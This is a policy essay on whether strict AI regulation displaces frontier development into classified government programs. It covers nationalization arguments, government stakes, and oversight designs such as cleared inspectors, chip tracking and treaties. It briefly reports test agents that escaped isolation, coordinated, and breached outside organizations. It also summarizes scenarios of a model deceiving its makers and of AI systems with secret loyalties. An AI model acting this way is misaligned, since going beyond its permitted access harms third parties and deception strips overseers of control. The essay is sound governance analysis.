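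The Pentagon has shown that it can write detailed controls on AI when it chooses to. Its software development rules, in force since 8 September 2026, treat AI-written code as unverified, require a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions, and require teams to record which models they used. Designated officials must also be able to audit approved AI services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules include exemptions for certain classified work, where such controls might matter most.

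### The commercial baseline in 2026

Oversight of commercial developers also had serious gaps in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

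Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Between May and August its agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, MeriTalk reported. In these cases the developers either did not know what their systems were doing or took months to tell the public. No regulator prevented the incidents, and existing laws mostly require reports afterward.

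The public response to the incident would be difficult to reproduce in a classified program. Hugging Face could speak publicly, METR investigated and published its findings, and other developers could check their own test environments for the same flaws. If agents from a secret program had broken into the same platform, Hugging Face would still have noticed the intrusion, but it might never have learned who was responsible. The agency running the program could have corrected its procedures without warning anyone else.

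Commercial oversight in 2026 was poor at preventing accidents but reasonably good at spreading the lessons from them. Moving development into a classified program would put the spread of lessons at risk more than the prevention of accidents.

### What can be said about k

A single value of k for a classified program would hide that some risks may rise while others fall. Suppose that before a rule, theft accounts for 30% of a project's risk, accidents for 50% and deliberate misuse by its owners for 20%. These shares and the changes in the table are hypothetical. The last column gives the share of work that can be displaced before the rule backfires, assuming the rule makes the remaining work 40% safer.

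| What changes in the classified program | k | Break-even displaced share |
|---|---|---|
| Theft risk halves; nothing else changes | 0.85 | Never backfires |
| Theft risk halves; accident risk doubles | 1.35 | 53% |
| Theft risk halves; accident risk doubles; misuse risk triples | 1.75 | 35% |

The evidence suggests that theft is less likely in a classified program, though the NSA and CIA leaks are a reason not to assume the risk is close to zero. Accidents are probably more likely, because fewer specialists can find errors and people outside the program can't learn from its mistakes. The risk of misuse is the hardest to judge, because a classified program keeps a model away from criminals but gives a government a powerful tool that courts and journalists can barely examine.

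How development moves into a classified program also affects k. If a company took its own researchers and safety tests into a classified contract, k might stay near 1, at least until delivery. It would probably be higher if an agency with little experience trained the model itself and relied on oversight offices as understaffed as the Pentagon's. An independent testing team with clearance and the power to halt a run could lower k in either case, but the unclassified provisions of NSPM-11 do not create one.

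## Arguments for and against nationalizing AI developers

The displacement claim can support nationalization as well as deregulation, because a state that will end up with the most dangerous work anyway could take it on openly. The argument has four steps:

1. Strict civilian rules will push the riskiest frontier development into state programs.
2. Legislators cannot prevent this by extending the rules to those programs.
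3. A program that a government plans in advance will have better oversight than one that grows out of a company's attempt to avoid a regulator.
4. The government should therefore take over frontier development deliberately.

Step 2 often goes unstated, and it is doubtful because a legislature with the votes to nationalize OpenAI would probably also have the votes to apply a safety law to defense contractors.

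Step 3 is the weakest, because officials can control a program without public oversight. Oversight requires people outside the program to find out what it is doing and be able to stop it. The American nuclear weapons plants had complete state control and very little outside oversight for decades. Nationalizing a developer would replace its directors with officials, but would not by itself give courts, journalists or congressional committees any new access. If the government also classified the work, they would lose some of the access they have now.

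The case for nationalization depends heavily on step 3, as the earlier break-even formula shows. Under a strict rule, total risk is (1 − d)(1 − s) + dk. Nationalizing all frontier development moves it into the state program, so d = 1 and total risk is k. If work is equally dangerous in a planned and an unplanned state program, nationalization beats the strict rule only when k is below 1 − s. The displaced share, d, cancels out of this comparison. With s = 0.4, the state program would have to be more than 40% safer than commercial development was before the rule, whether the rule would have displaced 5% of the work or 50%.

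Displacement strengthens the case for nationalization only if planning makes the state program safer. Suppose a rule would displace 30% of the work into improvised programs that are twice as dangerous, for a total risk ratio of 1.02. A planned program would be the better choice if its risk ratio were below 1.02. If the rule displaced only 10%, the planned program's ratio would have to be below 0.74. These inputs are hypothetical, and the formula leaves out any benefit from ending a race between companies.

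### Two cases for a takeover

The best-known recent arguments for nationalization do not rely on displacement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the security case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He argued that startups cannot keep Chinese intelligence from stealing their models and research secrets, and that a theft would erase the lead America needs to spend time on safety. He imagined a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site, and developers, cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture closer to defense contracting than to outright government ownership.

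Aschenbrenner wrote that he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in industry, but he made an exception for superintelligence, partly because it could give its owner enough power to overthrow a government. He preferred to put that power under a military chain of command, the courts and the Constitution rather than under an AI company's chief executive. He argued that constitutional checks have lasted for centuries, while AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

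The comparison fairly describes the companies' record. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. But courts and legislators can check only what they know about, and the government project Aschenbrenner predicts would be highly secret. If he is right, displacement would also be harder to detect, because a large state program would appear whatever civilian regulators did.

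In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a case from the left, calling for the public to seize AI companies without paying their owners. He objects to their economic power, the jobs they expect to eliminate and their growing role in the security state. He worries that civilian rules will be too weak, rather than strict enough to drive development elsewhere. He attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, under which, by his account, regulators could block a model's release only if it risked killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

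Ackerman describes seizing AI developers as a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". In practice, seizure would transfer the companies to the federal government, which runs the security state he distrusts. His objection would still apply to a nationalized developer unless it had something like an elected or independent board and a ban on secret military work.

### Competition and concentrated power

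*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) makes the free-market case against nationalization. Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns a company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, and argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, markets work by trial and error, while a government with a share in the industry would have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would address AI's harms through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

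Losing variety would matter for safety as well as growth, because if a single project chose a flawed training method, no rival would be using a different one. But Thierer's argument doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's point about theft, because competition gives each company a reason to spend less on security than the country might want. Treating every form of government involvement as one mistake also ignores that a passive 5% shareholding and a classified national laboratory have very different effects on who can see the work.

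Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared the options in more detail. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build AI that can do most human intellectual work. Their answers were mixed:

- **Racing.** A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the effect on the race with China was unclear. A bigger lead might allow more caution, or the project might alarm Beijing into a larger effort of its own.
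- **Security.** One project would be easier to guard and would get more government help. It would also be a more valuable target, and governments could help several companies protect themselves.
- **Power.** A merger would put far more power in the hands of whoever ran the project, and remove the limits that rival developers place on one another.

Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. Because they were unsure, they recommended work that would make either arrangement safer, rather than campaigning for or against merging.

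A coup today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants who may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that obstacle. It lists three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable models. A single secret project would almost guarantee such exclusive access and make secret loyalties harder for outsiders to detect.

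The same analysis applies to company executives, so keeping development private does not remove the risk. The risk is easier to contain, though, when several companies have models of similar ability and the government can enforce the law against all of them. The only comparable outside authorities over a government project are the courts and a legislature that may not have security clearance.

### What brings the state in

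Published scenarios of government takeover provide a rough test of the displacement claim because each includes a cause for the takeover. *Situational Awareness* attributes it to rivalry with China, fear of theft and the technology's military value. Aschenbrenner mentions licensing and safety standards only to dismiss them as inadequate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. China nationalizes its AI research because a chip shortage has left its companies behind. Chinese spies then steal one of OpenBrain's models. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain but hold off, partly because they fear it would slow the company down.

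Months later, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be deceiving its makers, and the government and the company form a joint oversight committee. The story then splits, and in the version where OpenBrain slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut rival American projects and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The resulting committee holds enormous power, and some of its members consider using that power for themselves.

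*Soft nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might control frontier AI, rejects the Manhattan Project as a model because AI already has an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and the wartime bomb program had no equivalent. The essay predicts that national-security concerns will instead lead the government to tighten control step by step. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a 2026 forum post, argues more narrowly that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, who could not accept companies having better cyber tools than the National Security Agency. The post predicts that the most capable models will end up in de facto partnerships between developers and the government.

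None of these four works makes civilian regulation the main cause of state control. The chip shortage in *AI 2027* comes closest, but it results from foreign export controls, not a domestic safety rule. Forecasters with similar interests wrote all four works while American civilian rules were light, so they had little reason to imagine a strict law pushing developers under government control. Even so, their scenarios contain several causes that would each be enough to bring about state control without such a law.

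### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization, broadly defined as government control over a developer without full ownership, has advanced further in 2026 than full nationalization. The government has several legal tools for it.

| Tool | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Set terms for the models the government buys and exclude suppliers that refuse | Weak against a company that does not need government business |
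| Defense Production Act | Put defense orders first, allocate materials and services, and demand information | Does not transfer ownership; most powers need periodic renewal |
| Export licenses | Restrict which foreigners can use a model | Do not directly stop training at home |
| Equity stakes | Give the government a share of profits and sometimes a veto | Legal authority over AI developers is uncertain |

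Neither the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic nor the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the government a say in what the company trained next.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, goes further. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before any others. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which might include chips or data center space. Hegseth threatened in February to use the act against Anthropic. It isn't clear that he could have made the company supply Claude without its two limits, and no court has decided the question. Commerce Department rules allow a supplier to refuse an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that either exception applied.

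The act can also support oversight. President Biden used it in his October 2023 order on AI to require developers to tell the government about very large training runs and their safety tests. This requirement gave officials more information but left companies in charge of their models, unlike a secret government takeover. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A license to operate would give the government more power than any of these tools. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before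 release. The proposal is still a framework, not a bill, and it does not define an AI company. It would combine strong public control with several kinds of outside scrutiny while leaving ownership private. It would also be the kind of strict civilian rule that people worried about displacement expect to push frontier development into military, state and offshore programs.

Officials can influence a company without any formal power over it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after a scandal over an alleged Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within days after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. The government owned no stake in Nvidia. Such pressure creates no public record of what officials asked for, so it receives less oversight than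 any other form of state control.

### Can a president seize an AI company?

Redwood Research says that a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. The claim about the act is correct. Title II of the original act let the president requisition equipment, supplies and facilities for national defense in return for payment. Congress let it lapse in 1953 and has never restored it. The remaining provisions let the president direct companies' production but do not transfer ownership.

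The first statement rests on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The principle still holds, but Redwood leaves out that Congress has already given that authority in some other laws.

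Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the government can seize its plant and run it to fill the order. Another law on industrial mobilization gives a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent. Lawyers could argue for years about whether model weights are goods, or whether a data center serving millions of ordinary customers produces something exclusively for the military. Under either law, the government would have to pay, and it would gain the use of a facility rather than ownership of the company. Redwood's conclusion that lasting nationalization would need Congress therefore still holds, but a temporary seizure is somewhat less remote than its summary suggests.

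Ackerman calls the Defense Production Act the "lever of victory" for his proposal, but the Act in its present form is the wrong tool. Congress could pass a new seizure law, but the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation, so a company's owners would not have to accept the "$20 and bus fare" of his subtitle. Some readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, and one told him about the large sums France paid owners when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

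Compensation might be the largest practical obstacle. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic could soon be worth trillions of dollars. The Trump administration has spent roughly $30 billion on all its equity deals, according to a Council on Foreign Relations total cited in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Buying one company for $3 trillion would cost about 100 times as much. A collapse in share prices would make a purchase cheaper, though still far more expensive than regulation.

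### Government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Talks about government stakes in AI companies began over money, not safety. Altman had promoted the idea to the administration for about a year when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, payable in stock (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Industry supporters had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. On 5 June 2026 the president said the government might take direct stakes (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026).

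OpenAI then offered the government 5% of the company, according to press reports in early July. In CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby gave Altman's explanation that Americans would share in the gains from AI, but also suggested that OpenAI may have wanted political goodwill or government contracts. According to reports in June, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held preliminary discussions with officials. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicted the claim about Anthropic in July, and both Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake.

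In an interview with TIME (2026) on 28 September, President Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier laboratories. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business. A president can therefore consider part-ownership while opposing strict rules, so interest in state ownership does not have to come from regulation.

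By early December the government had announced no stake in either company. Attention had moved to Nvidia after a report that the president was considering a stake in that company as well. He had told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

It is unclear how the government could legally acquire a stake in an AI developer. It bought its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing, but a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The administration has made dozens of investments without asking Congress for specific approval, but analysts told Mint that the legal authority for some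 of the structures is untested. A donated stake might not require an appropriation, but officials would still need authority to accept and manage the shares.

A government can own shares in a company without controlling it. Before the Intel deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares and not interfere in the business, according to Fortune (2025). Under the final terms, the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But in U.S. Steel it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A passive 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government income, while a golden share could give it power over specific decisions, such as moving a data center abroad or releasing a model.

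That income could make oversight worse. A 5% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $150 billion. If a regulator halted a dangerous training run and the share price fell by 10%, the government would lose $15 billion on paper. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to act as a neutral referee but now has a stake in some of the teams. The gains can be attractive, as with Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for shares that were worth as much as $61 billion at their peak and roughly $41 billion after an autumn sell-off, Mint reported.

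DeHaven expects the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 to investigate the existing stakes. On 29 October, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies, which would also rule out capital infusions, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution. The House measure would not be binding and concerns failing companies, so it does not clearly conflict with Sanders's plan to take stock from profitable ones.

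The scenarios mostly overlook financial failure as a route to state ownership. According to Fortune, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors after the 2008 crisis, when the company was close to bankruptcy. It received a stake of about 60% and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares. AI developers depend on heavy borrowing and investors' confidence. If one failed while the military relied on its models, officials might prefer to buy it rather than let its staff and technology go to the highest bidder. The state would then own a frontier developer even though no regulator had refused the company anything.

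## Rules that would follow the work when it moves

Legislators who expect a strict rule to displace development can extend it to the places where the work would go, or write separate rules for those places, instead of dropping the rule or taking over the developers. The table lists five designs for such rules.

| Design | What it does about the exits | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Duties tied to the developer or the training run | Closes defense contracts and foreign subsidiaries | The national legislature |
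| Cleared inspectors for exempt programs | Leaves the exit open but makes state programs safer | The legislature and, in practice, the head of government |
| Exemptions that need written reasons and expire | Makes defense contracts a less certain refuge | The legislature; in the EU, mainly national governments |
| Conditions on chips and data centers | Narrows the offshore exit | The United States and a few other chip-producing countries |
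| International agreements that include state programs | Limits what governments can do themselves | At least the United States and China |

### Duties tied to the developer or the training run

A law could require safety tests for every training run above a set amount of computation, whether the customer was a hospital, an army or the developer itself. A company that signed a defense contract after a regulator refused permission would still have the same duties. California's SB 53 comes close, since a federal contract removes only the duties that conflict with it. Congress could also cover runs that American companies and their subsidiaries carry out abroad, so that they could no longer avoid the rule by training in a rented Gulf data center.

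An AI law would have to explicitly make government agencies subject to its rules and penalties. The US hazardous waste law covered nuclear weapons plants for years before Congress let states enforce it there with fines. Without such wording, an AI law might bind a contractor but leave the regulator powerless over a model that an agency trained itself.

The regulator would need secure offices and staff with security clearances to read the reports, and the military would have to wait for tests that it might prefer to skip in a crisis. Developers could also split a training run, with one company stopping just below the threshold and another finishing the model. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computation used to train a model, whoever paid for it.

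### Cleared inspectors for exempt programs

If lawmakers will not let a civilian regulator into military programs, they can create a separate inspectorate for them. Congress did this for nuclear weapons in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with cleared staff that oversees safety at the weapons plants. The board makes recommendations to the energy secretary but cannot order the Department of Energy to act. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to information, and Congress had to strengthen the board's access rights the following year. An AI inspectorate limited to recommendations could warn about a training run but not halt it.

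Lawmakers would also have to decide which programs to inspect. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, found no binding standards for how armed forces design, validate or deploy AI. They propose extra oversight for systems that help select targets or advise on lethal force, if those systems also depend on machine learning that brings risks such as unpredictable escalation or failure in unfamiliar surroundings. A drone that picks out vehicles as targets would qualify, but a frontier model in a military laboratory would not until someone gave it a role in the use of force, however dangerous its other abilities. Inspectors would therefore need a separate trigger for inspection to cover displaced frontier development, such as the amount of computation used in training.

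Staffing would be the main cost, and the Pentagon already struggles to fill its posts in responsible AI. A president who opposed the inspectorate could also veto it. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues, well short of the two-thirds majorities that Congress needs to override a veto. The president could instead accept the inspectorate and then appoint people who rarely objected.

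### Exemptions that expire

A less ambitious reform would keep the exemptions but make officials justify each one. An agency head would have to state in writing which duty conflicted with which security need, send the statement to the relevant legislators, and renew it every year. This could deter displacement even if officials granted most requests. A frontier model takes months to train and may stay in use for years, so a developer that spent billions of dollars relying on a one-year exemption would be taking a risk.

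The American hazardous waste law already works this way. The president can exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if the country's paramount interest requires it, and must report the exemption and the reasons to Congress. President Clinton exempted the base near Groom Lake, and later presidents of both parties kept renewing the exemption. An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to object, but renewal can become a formality. Limiting the number of renewals, or requiring Congress to approve later ones, would make routine renewal harder.

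The paperwork would cost little, but a list of exemptions would be valuable to foreign spies, even if it were kept secret. In the EU, national governments would be responsible for most of this reform.

### Conditions on chips and data centers

Developers need advanced chips to train offshore, so governments that control the supply can attach conditions to it. An export license could require a foreign data center to report large training runs and admit auditors, no matter who rents the chips. If the operator refused, the exporting country could withhold the next delivery of chips.

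Officials would first have to know where the chips were. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time the reply takes to arrive sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A chip in southern Malaysia could reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the round trip through optical fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds.

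Officials can learn little about displacement from a chip's location alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for as separate things to verify. The chips that Chinese developers rented in Malaysia were there legally, so a location check would have found nothing wrong. To learn about the training runs, officials would have needed inspections or reports from the data center's operator. Inspections are better established than delay-based checks but much more intrusive.

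Congress is close to tightening the American controls. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills are meant to restrict China's access to the technology, not to enforce safety duties, though officials could use the same tracking for both.

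Accounts differ on how much tracking the Chip Security Act would require. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) then reported that the bill would not force chipmakers to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the commerce secretary could waive some of its rules. But House supporters said it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

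Smugglers would try to evade any such system. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that shell companies import chips legally into a third country, relabel them and send them on to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. The American agency responsible for stopping them has few resources to do so. Export conditions also have no effect on a data center at an American military base, because its chips never cross a border.

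### One training run under Belfield's proposal

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, combined several of these designs in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes four institutions:

- domestic regulation of large training runs;
- an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites;
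- a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT);
- a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models itself.

Countries that did not meet the agency's standards would not be able to import the best chips. Belfield thinks chips could be easier to control than nuclear materials, because many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

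A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would notify the national regulator and submit evidence that the run is acceptably safe. In the later stages of the proposal, the regulator could refuse permission. During training, auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean that a chip is doing undeclared work. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator would decide whether the company may release it. The international agency would check that everyone followed the common standards, first remotely and perhaps later by visiting the data center.

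If the company moves to a country without such rules, the members of the chips agreement would stop supplying that country. The company could still use the chips already there, but those chips would soon fall behind the newest generation. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, and a company outside it would struggle to train a frontier model anywhere.

The proposal has no provision for a defense ministry planning a training run of the same size. Its domestic duties fall on companies, and Belfield does not discuss whether they would apply to a contractor working for the military. If the ministry trained the model itself, no company would have to notify the regulator.

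The international agency would probably not fill this gap if it followed the nuclear model closely. The NPT does not require its five recognized nuclear powers to open their weapons programs to the IAEA. A similar agency for AI might inspect commercial data centers in the United States and never enter a military one. The chips agreement would put little pressure on Washington either, because the United States and its allies would have to withhold chips they control from an American program.

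The partnership comes closest to covering a military run, because its members would have to share information about when a run would begin and how much computation it would use. Belfield points out that a purely national project could hide the start of a run more easily. He wants national projects to join the partnership eventually. But he expects the US government to make the main decisions and its security agencies to guard the data centers, so the government would be well placed to keep some chips for its own program.

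Coverage therefore excludes models that a member government trains for itself. It may also exclude China, since Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely. He suggests that a "new START for AI", named after the US–Russian nuclear treaties, could become a fifth institution, but does not develop the idea.

### Agreements that include military programs

To verify a treaty on state programs, governments would have to let foreign inspectors or their instruments near military computers. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Governments later accepted inspectors at military sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that START I, signed in 1991,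 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

Missile inspectors could count and measure physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another with little disruption, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. The same chips can train a weather model or a targeting model, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which they were training might also see military data or learn how to copy the model.

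Security can also conflict with inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting AI data centers beside sensitive military sites, because that would make them harder to monitor. The draft superintelligence treaty's commentary, however, raises the option of treating AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. Soldiers and isolated networks would help protect a model from theft, but they would give the host government more reasons to keep inspectors out.

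Researchers are looking for ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that the declared uses of large numbers of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The evidence could come from security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete system based on any one of these could verify compliance by itself, so a government that faced all six would have to defeat each of them to cheat.

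The methods that rely on people could start soonest. They may also work worst in a classified program, where a whistleblower risks prison and officials can choose whom inspectors meet. The technical methods depend less on staff, but Baker and colleagues expect governments could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews and has not had formal peer review.

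Several papers focus on hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all data entering and leaving a data center, so that rival countries would not have to trust the same processor. A military data center with no internet connection would still need to take in data and send out results, but inspectors would have to watch every route, including hard drives carried in or out by staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only whether verification methods are technically feasible and leaves aside objections about sovereignty, which could be the largest obstacle at a military site.

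Even a reliable system would miss some military AI. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. An agency that adapted a finished commercial model for targeting would need far fewer chips.

The United States and China have not come close to agreeing on inspections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The reported agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not limit the models they train.

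The two governments also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said that each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If that system covered only companies, the other government might never hear about an accident in a military program.

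### If a rival ignores the rules

Duties that follow the developer and conditions on chips mainly lower d, the displaced share in the break-even formula, because developers can no longer avoid the rule by moving. Expiring exemptions also lower d, unless renewal is automatic. Inspectors with security clearances lower k, the risk ratio, and foreign inspectors in state programs could do the same. Data center audits raise s, the cut in risk for work that stays, by making it harder to hide a training run at home. With s = 0.4, inspectors who cut k from 2 to 1.5 would raise the break-even share from about 29% to 44%. If audits instead raised s to 0.5 and k stayed at 2, the share would rise only to 33%. These inputs are hypothetical, and the formula leaves out rivals that were never subject to the rule.

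Abiri argues that a country makes itself less secure when it drops safety rules to stay ahead of rivals, because hostile states and criminals soon acquire whatever its companies build. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, for example, and a breach at OpenAI the same year exposed details of its AI development. He sees cyberattacks and disinformation as the near-term dangers. Later, weakly regulated models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually governments might race to deploy systems that nobody could control.

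Defenders of deregulation can reply that a rival's state program will not follow the same rules. Abiri acknowledges that US officials have rejected a global pause for this reason. Baker and colleagues explain why this is a serious objection. If a badly secured system could escape human control or help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, a country that took precautions alone would still face the same danger from foreign systems, and would have weakened its own AI industry.

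Abiri answers that countries can verify one another's safety measures if they coordinate, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a treaty that stigmatized offensive programs while allowing defensive research. But that treaty has an inspectorate, unlike the biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union secretly violated. Verification for AI is still unfinished, so for now the objection Abiri is answering is persuasive against a strict limit on capability that only one side would obey. His evidence that technical leads disappear within months suggests that a country that slowed down could catch up, but also that its restraint would not delay dangerous capabilities for long.

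The reply is much weaker against rules that protect a country whatever its rivals do. Better security makes American models harder to steal even if Chinese laboratories train without restrictions. Testing a military model before deployment can prevent an accident that would harm the country's own forces, however reckless foreign programs are. The United States could therefore send cleared inspectors into its own programs without waiting for China to do the same. Banning the largest training runs in those programs would require either a verifiable treaty or intelligence good enough to show that China had stopped too.
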